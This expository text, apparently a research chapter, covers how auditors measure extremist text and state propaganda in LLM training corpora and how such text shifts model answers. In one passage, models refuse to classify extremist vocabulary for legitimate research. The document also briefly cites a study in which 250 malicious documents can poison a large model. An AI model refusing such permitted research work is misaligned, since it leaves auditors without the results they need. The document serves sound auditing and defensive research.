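An auditor cannot use a website list to find an extremist comment on a gardening forum. That requires searching the text, and scanning the whole corpus for every query would be far too slow. An inverted index avoids these scans. Like the index at the back of a book, it lists where each word occurs, recording both the documents and the positions within them. To find the phrase "climate change", the search engine takes the lists for the two words and keeps the documents where "change" comes immediately after "climate".

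Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, used the search engine Elasticsearch to index about 1.5 terabytes of FineWeb-2, the multilingual counterpart of FineWeb. They indexed the German, French, Italian and Swiss German text, which the SwissAI project had already filtered for its own model. The German text took about eight hours to index. The smaller French text took about fifteen because they had divided it into too few pieces.

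Before adding a document to the index, the software converts it to lower case, removes accents and very common words, and cuts off word endings, so that "climate" and "climates" both become "climat". It also stores a less processed copy for searches that need the exact form of a word. The table gives the average time for each kind of query, in milliseconds:

| Query | What it finds | German | French | Italian | Swiss German |
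|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | Documents with at least one of the words | 185 | 191 | 156 | 11 |
| Exact | One word in exactly the form given | 177 | 107 | 109 | 6 |
| Phrase | The words in order, with no gap or a small one | 87 | 193 | 71 | 11 |
| Fuzzy | Words that differ by one or two characters | 3,463 | 2,055 | 1,175 | 38 |

Altemir Marinas and colleagues' fuzzy queries took more than two seconds on average in German and French, although their abstract gives two seconds as the upper limit. Fuzzy queries help find misspellings, including deliberate ones, but they are slower because the engine also has to look up every similar word. On the tiny Swiss German index, phrase queries for 300-word passages took about a tenth of a second, which is fast enough to search for copied text.

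Other tools are more limited. A Bloom filter, a compact table of what a corpus contains, can be used to prove that a term is absent, but not to find where or how often a term occurs. Infini-gram, which covers Dolma and several other corpora, finds exact matches within milliseconds but does not directly support fuzzy searches.

### Searches with lists of slurs and false claims

To test the FineWeb-2 index, Altemir Marinas and colleagues searched it for the terms in Weaponized Words, a multilingual dictionary of slurs and insults. They print the top results for one German entry, a rude way of telling someone to shut up. These include a joke encyclopedia, a collection of sayings and a band's online shop selling a mug with the phrase on it, and none is extremist.

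The average German phrase query returned about 7,600 hits. The real average is probably higher, because Elasticsearch stops counting at 10,000 by default and every reported average is below that limit, some only just. Researchers would need to change this setting before using hit counts as data.

They also searched part of FineWeb-Edu-score-2, an English collection of pages selected for educational value, for a list of misinformation phrases that ChatGPT had generated. Of the top five results for the exact phrase "vaccines cause autism", only one clearly made the claim. A blog post asked the question and answered no, and another page reported a court ruling that there was no evidence for the claim. The other two described lawsuits by parents who believed it. A search for any of the words in the phrase also returned both claims and refutations, including a parenting site's explanation that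 the measles vaccine does not cause autism.

A hit count measures how many documents discuss a claim, including those that deny it. The top results are not a representative sample of the hits, because Elasticsearch ranks documents partly by how often they contain the search terms, and a careful refutation may repeat a claim many times. To estimate how many documents promote the claim, an auditor has to read a random sample of the hits. If there are 10,000 hits and 20% of the sample promotes the claim, the search has found about 2,000 such documents. This is a minimum for the whole corpus, since other documents promote the claim in different words.

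One of the two pages about lawsuits was an Associated Press report republished by Infowars, a conspiracy site. The text was ordinary news, but the keyword search flagged it for its subject, and a website search would have flagged it for its publisher.

Cutting off word endings creates more false hits. A search for "transtrenders", an insult for people accused of pretending to be transgender, returned a dictionary definition, articles criticising the word, and the website of an investment firm called Transtrend. The fuzzy version of the query added general pages about transgender people because the words are similar.

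The problem grows with the size of the index. In their later work on the Apertus training data, Altemir Mariñas and colleagues counted about 1.246 billion English hits for Weaponized Words, and the most common English terms related to sex. They also searched for the obscene words that C4's builders had used. The French list had 202.5 million hits, compared with 14.9 million for the German list. Three words accounted for 94% of the French hits: *péter*, a vulgar verb that matches the name Peter when the software removes accents; *bitte*, which is vulgar in French but means "please" in German; and *con*, an insult in French that means "with" in Spanish and Italian. The index combined many European languages, so unless the search separated them, most of the French hits were probably innocent words in other languages.

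The Post's journalists found 72,000 mentions of "swastika" in C4, according to Storybench. Neo-Nazis use the word, but so do historians of the Second World War and writers on Hinduism. The count alone is therefore weak evidence of extremism in the corpus.

### Choosing between the two searches

A website search is enough to determine whether a particular site is in the corpus. It also works when nearly everything on a site belongs to the class being measured, as with the sites of the pro-Kremlin Pravda network. It works badly on sites with mixed content. In the Dolma check, message board comments and pages from general information sites supplied more documents than the openly extremist sites did. An auditor can recognise a mixed site by reading a few dozen randomly chosen pages. If they differ widely, the number of pages does not indicate how much extremist text the site holds.

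Moved domains are easier to miss because they make the count too low. Kiwi Farms appears in the Dolma table under two addresses, and a search for only one of them could have missed some of its five documents. A site may have moved if its pages suddenly disappear from later crawls while people still discuss it. Searching the text for the site's name or the standard wording on its pages can then turn up the new address.

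Keyword searches work best for names and phrases that have few other uses, such as the title of a manifesto. They fail on coded language, which Nikolaev and Mattheis found mixed with openly hateful language in the documents they read. The auditor's word list will not include unfamiliar codes, and if it includes a code based on an ordinary word, most of the hits will be harmless.

An auditor can use a website search to measure how much a word list misses. The auditor reads a sample of pages from known extremist sites and checks what share of the extremist pages contain any word on the list. If the list finds only 30 of 100 such pages, it will probably miss most extremist text elsewhere too. The auditor can also look in the missed pages for words to add. Websites that keep appearing in keyword results can be added to the list of sites once someone has read enough of their pages to rule out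 archives and newspapers.

Neither search can reliably distinguish extremist statements from quotations of them. A slogan appears in the index in the same form whether a supporter posted it, a reporter quoted it or an investigator published a leaked chat containing it. A cluster of hits on news sites, archives or academic pages suggests quotation, but only a reader or a classifier that uses context can identify the author's stance.

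## Tracing known propaganda and manifestos into a corpus

An auditor who has a copy of a manifesto or a state news article can search a corpus for that text. A program compares each document with the known text and flags those that share a lot of wording. This method needs no list of suspicious websites or words. It cannot find texts that the auditor has not collected, and it usually misses paraphrases.

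Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, used this method to look for Chinese state-coordinated media, which is news text that the government scripts or curates. Such text is propaganda but seldom extremist, though tracing it involves many of the same technical problems as tracing a manifesto.

### Comparing runs of five words

The program first cuts every text into overlapping runs of five words, or 5-grams. Chinese has no spaces between words, so Waight and colleagues used another program beforehand to divide the text into words. Two writers rarely choose the same five words in a row, except in set phrases, so texts that share many 5-grams usually have a common source.

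The program then scores each pair of texts by cosine similarity, which ranges from 0 (no shared n-grams) to 1 (the same n-grams in the same proportions). In the simplest case, where the counts record only whether an n-gram occurs, the score is the number of shared n-grams divided by √(*p* × *r*), where *p* and *r* are the numbers of distinct n-grams in the page and the reference text. Waight and colleagues counted a document as a match if its highest score against any reference article was at least 0.2.

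A second measure, containment, divides the number of shared n-grams by the page's own total. The two can disagree sharply, as four invented cases show:

| Page | Page n-grams | Reference n-grams | Shared | Cosine | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial reprint of a news article | 100 | 400 | 60 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Extract from a manifesto, with nothing added | 50 | 4,000 | 50 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
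| News report that quotes a speech at length | 600 | 400 | 150 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Long forum thread with a whole article pasted in | 20,000 | 400 | 400 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

At a threshold of 0.2, the program finds the partial reprint but misses the manifesto extract, even though every word of the extract comes from the manifesto. A page of entirely copied text scores √(*p*/*r*), so it reaches 0.2 only if it is at least 4% as long as the reference text. An extract from this manifesto would need at least 160 n-grams, and an extract from a book of 100,000 n-grams would need at least 4,000. The threshold works better for news, because an article and its reprints tend to be similar in length.

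Containment finds the manifesto extract but misses the forum thread, where the pasted article is only 2% of the page. It also gives a full score to a page that contains only a Bible verse if the manifesto quotes the same verse. An auditor can reduce both problems by splitting long texts and pages into passages and requiring a minimum number of shared n-grams. If the auditor splits the manifesto into passages of 200 n-grams, the 50-n-gram extract has a cosine similarity of 0.50 with the passage it came from.

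Neither measure reflects the writer's attitude. The news report in the table matches because it quotes 150 n-grams of a speech that state media also printed, and it would still match if the reporter refuted every line. Independent outlets often use the same quotations as state ones. *Exposing the obscured influence of state-controlled media* estimates that when Radio Echo Moscow, its example of an independent outlet, used a quotation after state media had, state media were the cause in 24.7% of cases. Two pages may also match because both copied a third text, such as a law or an official announcement.

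### Chinese state media in CulturaX

Waight and colleagues used two reference collections. Blueprint for Free Speech's *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses* reports that one contained 530,694 newspaper articles that follow government scripts and the other contained 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, a study app linked to the Communist Party.

The scripted articles come from earlier work by four of the same researchers, summarised in *Speaking with One Voice* by SCCEI, a Stanford research centre. They looked for near-identical articles that appeared on the same day in at least 10 of 46 Chinese newspapers, and checked the pattern against more than 1,000 leaked propaganda directives. Weather reports and football results rarely appear in such large clusters. More than 60% of the scripted articles concern nationalism and politics, but the collection also includes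 a factual report on heavy rain and the response to it. A match therefore shows that the state coordinated a text, but an auditor has to read it to find out whether it promotes anything.

The researchers compared both collections with the Chinese part of CulturaX, which has 189.5 million documents. About 3.1 million of these (1.64%) matched, according to a page on the study's companion website, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* Documents that mention political leaders or institutions matched far more often, with a peak of 24% for those with keywords about plenums, the meetings of the party's Central Committee. This higher rate probably affects a model's answers about plenums more than the overall share, because a model learns about plenums mainly from documents that mention them.

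The 1.64% figure could overstate or understate the amount of state-coordinated text. It includes independent reports that quote official speeches at length, and it excludes state articles missing from both collections. Blueprint for Free Speech notes that the researchers call their measure "not perfect".

Waight and colleagues also point out that the matches outnumber documents from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. This comparison exaggerates the difference because it includes copies of state-coordinated text on any site but excludes copies of Wikipedia's text on other sites. People who build training datasets also often add Wikipedia separately, so its share of the finished training data may be larger than its share of the web text.

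A search by website gives a much lower figure for Chinese. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) compiled 1,183 web addresses of state media outlets and searched for them in FineWeb and FineWeb-2. These outlets supplied only 0.2% of the Chinese pages. Reprints probably explain part of the gap. SCCEI reports that about 10% of the homepage articles on Sina.com, a popular news portal, were scripted between 2012 and 2019. A search for state websites would miss those articles, which text matching can find. The two figures also come from different corpora with different filters, so the gap does not measure how much a website search misses.

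The website search covers many more languages, and the share of pages from state media varies widely among them. State media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, 8.3% of the Turkmen and 7.8% of the Belarusian. Li and colleagues count independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media, so not all of these pages are propaganda. For Uyghur, 58.5% of the state media pages come from outlets under government control.

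State media make up only 0.2 to 0.6% of the English pages in each crawl, but the share of these state-media pages from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. These figures apply each outlet's 2025 classification to every year. With the 2022 classification, the share rises from 33% to 82%, so the trend does not depend on recent relabelling. Li and colleagues attribute the latest jump to publishers, most of them independent, that now block crawlers. A builder who respects publishers' wishes may therefore end up with a corpus in which more of the state media is government-controlled.

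### Testing a closed model's memory

Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can run such a comparison on the text that trained GPT-4 or Claude. An outsider can instead give a model the beginning of a known passage and see whether it produces the rest. If it does, the passage was probably in its training data.

Waight and colleagues used LASSO regression to choose the 20-word phrases that best distinguish state-coordinated media from ordinary Chinese text in CulturaX, 1,000 from each. They gave five commercial models the first half of each phrase and compared their continuations with the real endings. The models completed 3 to 10% of the state media phrases, which Waight and colleagues describe as equal to or higher than the rate for ordinary web text.

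Their test for a correct completion is fairly loose. They counted the single-character changes needed to turn the model's continuation into the real ending, divided that count by the length, and accepted any result below 0.4 (see the companion page *Memorization Evidence*). For a 20-character ending, a continuation with seven wrong characters still counts as memorised.

Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, quotes the researchers' inference that the models were exposed to these phrases "at some point in the training phase". That is likely for many of the phrases, but a model can also complete text it was not trained on. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) lists passages that a model still completed after researchers had filtered them out of its training data. They include text that anyone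 who knows the pattern can continue, such as a list of American presidents with their dates, a calendar of consecutive days and a repeated heading.

Official Chinese slogans are also formulaic, so a model may guess the end of one from its many variants. The newsletter article *State Media Influences LLM Responses* asserts that a model without the phrases in its weights would complete almost none of them. Researchers could check this by also testing the model on similar state media phrases published after its training ended, since the completion rate on those would show how much it can guess.

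Whether a model can complete a passage also depends on the kind of text. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) tested a small OLMo model by giving it the first 25 tokens of documents it had trained on and checking whether it produced the next 25. It often did so for software licences and other boilerplate, which appear on many pages. The test may miss a text that appears only once, so a failed completion is weak evidence that the text was absent.

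Messing, one of the study's authors, repeated the test on models from 2026 and found much higher rates. Newer and larger models probably do memorise more, but the revised test also made matches more likely. The newer models could write up to 256 tokens, compared with 64 for the older ones, and the scoring looked for the best match anywhere in the output, so a longer output had more chances to match. Only the newer models were told to continue the text without comment. The comparison between state media and ordinary text is more reliable than the one between old and new models, because both kinds of phrase went through the same procedure.

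### Russian and Chinese operations in Common Crawl

*Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), looked for influence operations in Common Crawl and then in Meta's model Llama 3.1 405B Base. A base model continues whatever text it receives because it has not yet gone through post-training, the stage that shapes how it answers users. DFRLab gave the model the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it wrote the rest.

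The audit covers material that got different distances along the path from a website to a model:

| Material | In Common Crawl | Completed by Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| English-language site of the Pravda network | About 40,000 pages by November 2025 | Most of it is too recent to test |
| RT article on supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Almost word for word |
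| Reliable Russian News, part of Russia's Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | No |
| Pages from Glassbridge, a network of pro-China sites | Empty shells | No |
| Press release from China's CGTN, linked to Glassbridge | Readable text | Almost word for word |

In November 2024, Common Crawl held only 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site, but it began visiting the site much more often that month. The site publishes a sitemap, a directory of links that helps crawlers find every page. Even 40,000 pages would be only 0.002% of a monthly crawl of two billion pages.

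Common Crawl saved the Glassbridge pages without their article text because the pages load it with JavaScript after a browser opens them, and its crawler does not run JavaScript. The crawler could read the network's press releases because they did not depend on JavaScript.

Different evidence is needed to show that a text is in a crawl, that it is in a training set, and that a model has memorized it. A search of Common Crawl can show that the text is in the crawl. Confirming that it is in a training set requires access to that set, because each builder filters and deduplicates the crawl differently. A completion test can show that a model has memorized the text, which suggests it was in the training set, but the test seldom identifies which website supplied it. For example, DFRLab credits its image of the CGTN release to PR Newswire, a mainstream distribution service, so Llama may have learned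 the text there instead of from a Glassbridge site.

DFRLab concludes that propaganda has already compromised training data. Llama's completion of the RT article is good evidence that it trained on at least one piece of Kremlin disinformation, but one article can't show how common such material is. RT's presence in a training set is unsurprising, since it was among the 100 largest sources in C4. The completion isn't evidence about Pravda, because most Pravda articles appeared after Llama's training data ended in December 2023.

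DFRLab also predicts that the Pravda pages "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses", but their presence in a crawl doesn't establish this. A corpus builder may filter them out, and even if they remain, their effect probably depends on how much other text covers the same subjects. Using the method Waight and colleagues applied to plenums, an auditor could collect all the documents that mention a particular claim and count how many come from the Pravda network. If a quarter of them did, the prediction would be much more plausible.

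DFRLab cites a 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute as evidence that 250 malicious documents can compromise a large model. But attackers design malicious documents to produce a particular effect, so only a separate experiment could show that 250 ordinary propaganda articles would change the opinions a model expresses.

DFRLab treats Llama's failure to complete Doppelgänger articles as proof that archiving a text does not guarantee that a model trains on it. The principle is correct, but the failed completions do not prove it, because Llama may have trained on the articles too few times to repeat them.

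### From training text to answers

Text can affect the opinions a model expresses even if the model cannot reproduce the text. To measure this effect, Waight and colleagues gave additional pretraining to Llama-2-13b, an older open-weight model from Meta. They trained separate versions on scripted news, on other news from state-controlled outlets and on general Chinese web text. They then asked each version about Chinese leaders and institutions, and used GPT-4o to compare its answers with those of a Llama 2 model without the extra pretraining.

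*How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* reports that, after training on 6,400 scripted documents, a model gave the more favourable answer in roughly 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, but after 64,000 scripted documents it answered that China is a democracy. The training also affected answers in other languages, especially Japanese and Chinese in traditional characters, which share tokens with the training text.

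Some of the shift came from training on Chinese text of any kind, since all three versions became more favourable. Scripted news had the largest effect, followed by other state news and then general web text. The gap between scripted news and other state news is therefore a better measure of the effect of scripting than the full 80%, though it may partly reflect a difference in subject, since scripted news is so heavily political.

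The experiment also exposed the model to scripted news more heavily than ordinary pretraining would. The scripted version trained on nothing but scripted news at the very end of its pretraining, whereas about one in 60 Chinese documents in CulturaX contains state-coordinated text. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* acknowledges that recently added documents have more influence on a model and advises caution for that reason. The experiment shows that such text can make a model more favourable to the Chinese government, but not how large the effect is at the text's natural share of a corpus. A more realistic test would mix the documents into a corpus from the start, as some experiments on toxic text do.

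If commercial models had learned from state-coordinated media, their answers should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. *State Media Influences LLM Responses* tested this with 828 political prompts in both languages. Nine annotators compared GPT-3.5's paired answers without knowing which prompt had produced which answer. For prompts about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time. For prompts about other countries, they did so 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance and shows that GPT-3.5 was not simply more positive about everything in Chinese.

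The result also held in the same article's test of 822 political queries from a public collection of real users' ChatGPT conversations. The answer to the Chinese version was more favourable in nearly 75% of cases for Claude 3 Sonnet and about 68% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o judged its own answers, and another Claude model judged Claude's.

A later replication with nine newer models used a panel of six models as judges, so the result depends less on any single judge. The companion page *Model Audit* reports that every model was again more favourable to China in Chinese than in English. The gap was small for DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 59%, because its English answers already favoured the Chinese government, so a small gap doesn't show that a model is neutral. The replication also left out prompts that a model refused to answer in either language, which removed more than a fifth of the prompts for DeepSeek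 V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. For each country, the researchers put about 135 questions to the models in English and in that language, then compared the answers with the country's press freedom score (*Cross-National Audit* gives the design). Where the press was less free, models gave answers more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. For the newer models, Messing reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers.

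That relationship is very strong, but the researchers state that it is only a correlation. Countries with little press freedom also differ in wealth, in how much text is online in their languages, and perhaps in how well models translate those languages. The audits of commercial models have a similar limit, because nobody outside the companies can remove state media from the training data and compare the results. Developers may also have trained their models to answer political questions more cautiously in some languages.

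Good Authority describes how governments can also shape training text by forbidding criticism, which leaves less critical text for crawlers to collect, even on websites that never print a scripted article. The audits cannot separate this effect from that of state-coordinated text. The difference matters to anyone building a corpus because filtering out scripted articles does not make up for criticism that was never published.

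### Applying the method to manifestos

Waight and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and DFRLab all traced state media, so their figures don't measure how many copies of terrorist manifestos or magazines a corpus contains. An auditor could count these copies using the same method with several changes.

The reference collection would need every known version of each manifesto, including translations, because a 5-gram will not match its translation. The auditor would split each version into passages and test each passage using containment or a low cosine threshold. To save time, the auditor could first search a full-text index for a few distinctive passages, then run the full comparison only on documents that contain at least one of them.

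Suppose a search for a manifesto finds 500 documents. Some will be complete copies, others news reports that quote a few lines, and others academic articles that discuss long extracts. Sorting the documents by how much of the manifesto they contain separates most complete copies from most news reports. Someone then needs to read the documents in the middle of the list to check whether the author comments critically on the quoted text. For memorisation, the report should give the number of complete copies, including those on archives and research sites.

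If the auditor can test a model trained on that corpus, a completion test would show whether the model memorized any of the text in those copies. The test should include control passages in the same style that the model cannot have seen, such as passages the auditor has written for the test. Because the test prompts the model to write extremist text, the auditor can have a program score each continuation and then delete it, and publish only the scores.

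## Toxicity and ideology classifiers

Classifiers can find extremist pages that searches for known websites, words or passages miss. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found eight strategies for filtering harmful text. The tools range from word lists to large language models, and they generally need more computation the more context they take into account. Most of them detect toxicity, meaning rude, abusive or hateful language, which only partly overlaps with extremism.

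### From word lists to large language models

A word-list classifier takes less computing than any other kind. It compares the words in a page with a list and flags the page if it finds enough matches. Soldaini and colleagues timed C4's filtering rules, which are simple text checks of this sort, at 122 processor-hours per terabyte. At that speed, one large server can process 200 terabytes of raw text in about five days.

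Measured toxicity depends heavily on the list used. In *What's In My Big Data?*, a list of "toxic triggers" matched only 0.01% of C4 documents, while a small statistical classifier labelled 5.75% toxic. The first figure is low because C4's builders had already removed pages with obscene words. The second may be too high because a document counted as toxic if the classifier flagged any of its sentences. A classifier that wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless sentences would flag about 6% of harmless 30-sentence documents. The trigger list also ranked a collection of research papers as the most toxic corpus in the study.

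Dolma's filter uses fastText, a method that represents each word as a list of numbers, averages these lists over a sentence and computes a score from the average. Its training data, the Jigsaw Toxic Comments, came from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Unlike a word list, the filter can give weight to any word that is common in hateful comments. But averaging discards most of the word order, so the filter is poorly suited to telling a threat from a report of a threat.

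HateBERT, which takes word order into account, is a version of BERT trained further on posts from communities that Reddit had banned for abusive content. BERT is a neural network from 2018 that represents each word based on the words around it. HateBERT needs much more computation than fastText and can process only 512 tokens at a time, or fewer than 400 words.

Perspective API, a web service from Google's Jigsaw unit, gives a comment a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Researchers have long treated these scores as a standard. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close after 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access after February. Once the service closes, nobody will be able to repeat an audit that relied on it. Jigsaw has also retrained the model without notice, so scores from different years may not be comparable.

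Some developers have trained substitutes for Perspective. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) describes a neural network trained on 320,000 labelled comments to reproduce Perspective's performance. The evaluation measured how closely its scores correlated with Perspective's on 50,000 Common Crawl documents. A high correlation would show that the network reproduces Perspective's scores, but not that those scores are accurate.

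Mendu and colleagues built HarmFormer to label whole web pages as Safe, Topical or Toxic for each of their five kinds of harm. It can process only 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, at a time, so it will miss a call for violence near the end of a long page unless the user splits the page. They trained it on about 250,000 pages that OpenAI's GPT-4o had labelled.

Prompting a large language model is the most expensive method. The auditor writes out the definition, adds a few worked examples and asks the model to label each page. This requires no training, and the auditor can change the definition by editing the prompt. Mendu and colleagues' prompt, TTP, also has GPT-4o reason step by step before it answers. They used it to label three million pages, a tiny part of a corpus with billions of documents.

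### Polite extremism and harmless swearing

Annotators labelled the Jigsaw comments for insults, threats, obscenity and hatred of groups, but not for whether a comment promotes an ideology. A classifier trained on those labels therefore measures how hostile the wording is. It can give a low score to a polite essay in favour of expelling an ethnic minority and a high score to friends swearing at each other about football.

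Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, give examples from Common Crawl of filters missing harmful text and flagging harmless text. None of the four filters they tested flagged a sentence claiming that the Democratic Party is letting in huge numbers of foreigners to gain voters, a claim close to the "Great Replacement" conspiracy theory. Dolma's filter did flag a sentence about how doctors examine warts, which mentioned scraped skin and blood clots.

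Scoring single sentences makes a classifier more likely to miss extremist text. An essay may begin with birth rates, move on to crime and end by proposing separate territories, without any sentence that is hateful by itself. Lowering the threshold does not solve the problem if the essay scores lower than a football chat, because any threshold low enough to catch the essay also catches the chat.

Hate filters can miss even openly violent text. Nikolaev and Mattheis found direct calls for violence in Dolma, although its builders had run their hate filter on the web text. The filter's loose threshold may partly explain this.

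### Accuracy on labelled web pages

Mendu and colleagues tested several tools on the 491 web pages that their two experts had labelled. They summarise the results with F1, which combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), so it is low if either one is low. For Toxic pages of any kind, the results were:

| Tool | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the TTP prompt | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
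| Gemini 2 Flash, same prompt | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Perspective API | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 27B, same prompt | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| A DeepSeek R1 model, same prompt | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

To use Perspective on long pages, they split each page into 500-character pieces and took the highest score, with a threshold of 0.4. Most of the pages it flagged were Toxic, but it missed about half of the Toxic pages. The comparison is a little unfair because the test includes health disinformation and guides to buying drugs, which Jigsaw did not design Perspective to detect.

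The other language models did worse than GPT-4o partly because Mendu and colleagues had refined the prompt on GPT-4o. An auditor who switches models, even to a newer and more capable one, should therefore test the prompt again.

The results for each kind of harm are less encouraging for anyone looking for extremist text. In this table, the experts' labels are the standard for the prompt, but the prompt's own labels are the standard for HarmFormer:

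| Harm | Prompt: precision | Prompt: recall | Prompt: F1 | HarmFormer: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Ideological harm | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Sexual content | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Illegal activities | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Any of the five | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The combined score for all harms is higher than most of the others because a page counts as correct even if the tool flags it for the wrong harm. Pornography, which is easy to recognise, also raises the score. Extremist text falls mainly under the first two rows, where the prompt missed about four in ten Toxic pages. The test contained only 50 pages that were Toxic for ideological harm, so the prompt's true recall on such pages could plausibly be between 43% and 70%.

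Recall may be lower still on an ordinary corpus because of how Mendu and colleagues chose the test pages. They ran a broader GPT-4o prompt on a million pages and took candidates from the roughly 50,000 it selected, so an extremist page that GPT-4o missed at that stage was unlikely to enter the test. The broader prompt did find all of about 200 pages they had collected beforehand, but they had collected those by searching for the harms by topic, which tends to turn up obvious examples.

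HarmFormer's 0.61 for ideological harm measures how well it agrees with the prompt, which makes many mistakes. HarmFormer found 57% of the pages that the prompt had labelled Toxic for ideological harm, and the prompt found 57% of the pages that the experts had labelled Toxic. If HarmFormer found only pages that the prompt would also find, its recall against the experts' labels would be about 0.57 × 0.57, or 32%. It probably finds some pages that the prompt misses, so its true recall may be higher. Mendu and colleagues could measure this directly by running HarmFormer on the 491 expert-labelled pages.

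The prompt scored 0.80, HarmFormer 0.73 and Perspective 0.66 on 1,680 sentences that OpenAI had published with labels for sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm. These labels are independent of the prompt, but the sentences are short and the categories do not include ideological harm.

### Pages that report hateful acts

Mendu and colleagues attribute the prompt's low score on hate and violence to pages that only report a hateful statement or act. A court report may contain the same slurs and threats as a page that endorses them. The only difference may be a phrase that attributes the words to the defendant. If a program splits the page into pieces, that phrase may be separated from the threat.

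Most of HarmFormer's false positives were reporting pages too. The prompt had mislabelled some reporting pages in the training data, and HarmFormer learned the same mistake. The prompt also labelled the test pages, so HarmFormer's answers counted as correct when they repeated the prompt's errors, and as wrong when they correctly identified a news report that the prompt had called Toxic.

If a classifier flags hateful statements even when a page only reports them, a builder who filters with it will delete news coverage of hate crimes, and an auditor who counts its flags will overestimate how much text promotes hatred. One possible remedy is to ask a language model separately whether the page contains a hateful statement and whether the author endorses it. An auditor would still need to test this method on labelled pages that report on hatred.

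### Coded vocabulary

Extremists also use words that a classifier may not recognise. De Kock and colleagues collected 19.4 million posts from an incel forum and from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. For each forum, they used a statistical method to pick 3,050 words that seemed characteristic of the group. A sociologist specialising in the group then judged whether using each word would suggest that the writer belonged to it. The researchers tested whether seven language models could reproduce these judgements.

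The best model, Meta's Llama 3.3, reached an F1 of 0.80 on the incel words and 0.64 on the Stormfront words. These scores are hard to compare because 46% of the incel words were group vocabulary, but only 13% of the Stormfront words were. A program that labeled every word as group vocabulary would score 0.63 on the incel list and 0.23 on the Stormfront list. Incel vocabulary is also easier to spot because the forum's users build many words from the same few parts. When words built from seven common parts were removed, the best score fell from 0.80 to 0.71.

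Recognising a coded word is easier than explaining it. Given only a definition of in-group language, Llama 3.3 correctly defined 44.7% of the incel terms. Given detailed instructions and ten posts using each term, it correctly defined 90.3%. With the same kind of information, it correctly defined only 73.5% of the Stormfront terms, many of which are acronyms or symbols that context does not explain. In one post, it interpreted slang for committing a mass murder as a reference to extreme distress or rage.

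Additional posts can also mislead a model. For one term with both an innocent and a transphobic meaning, all ten example posts used the innocent one. In the word test, example posts made the models more likely to label any word as group vocabulary, which raised recall but lowered precision. A web page usually contains only one or two uses of a term, so an auditor cannot count on the 90.3% result, but could get closer to it by collecting other uses of the term from the corpus and adding them to the prompt.

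Sometimes a model refused to define a term because the prompt did not explain that the question was for research. If an auditor's program records a refusal as "not extremist", the most hateful pages may go uncounted. The auditor should record refusals separately and have someone read the pages the model refused to classify.

A smaller classifier can learn the vocabulary through more training. De Kock and colleagues took XLM-T, a multilingual network already adapted to social media, and trained it to predict hidden words in about nine million posts from each forum. They then trained it on Counter, the dataset of mostly jihadist and far-right posts with graded labels. The forum training raised its English F1, averaged over the six levels of radicalisation, from 0.56 to 0.60. Hidden-word training on incel posts alone gave a similar gain, which suggests that some features of extremist language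 carry over from one ideology to another.

The gain was smaller in French, probably because most of the forum posts are in English. Even before this extra training, Riabi and colleagues' XLM-T classifier for calls for action scored 0.66 in French and 0.65 in English but only 0.59 in Arabic. A single multilingual score would hide the lower result in Arabic, where most of the posts are jihadist.

### Classifiers trained on neo-fascist posts

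In *FASCIST-O-METER*, Garrido Veliz, Semmann and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to detect extremist ideology directly. They drew 1,000 random posts from a collection of nearly 650,000 from Stormfront and Iron March, a neo-Nazi forum. Three crowd workers in the United States labelled each post, and the final labels marked 611 as neo-fascist. The best small model, which other researchers had trained to detect homophobic posts, reached an F1 of 0.84. The best large model, GPT-4o mini with a few examples in its prompt, reached 0.87.

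A program that labeled every post neo-fascist would score about 0.76, so these scores are less impressive than they look. GPT-4o mini had a recall of 0.91 and a precision of 0.83. If the test posts had the same mix of labels as the full set, it wrongly flagged about 29% of the posts that were not neo-fascist. Given no examples, Google's Gemma 2 flagged nearly all the neo-fascist posts but also more than half of the others. The test set contained only 100 posts, so a few posts account for the gap between 0.84 and 0.87.

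The labels are also uncertain. Garrido Veliz and colleagues reported low agreement among the crowd workers and found mislabelled posts when they examined the errors. Workers were supposed to label a post neo-fascist only if it fitted the general definition and contained at least one talking point from a list. The list includes hatred of minorities and praise for political violence, but also disdain for taxes and public institutions. A worker who checked only the list could label an ordinary libertarian complaint as neo-fascist.

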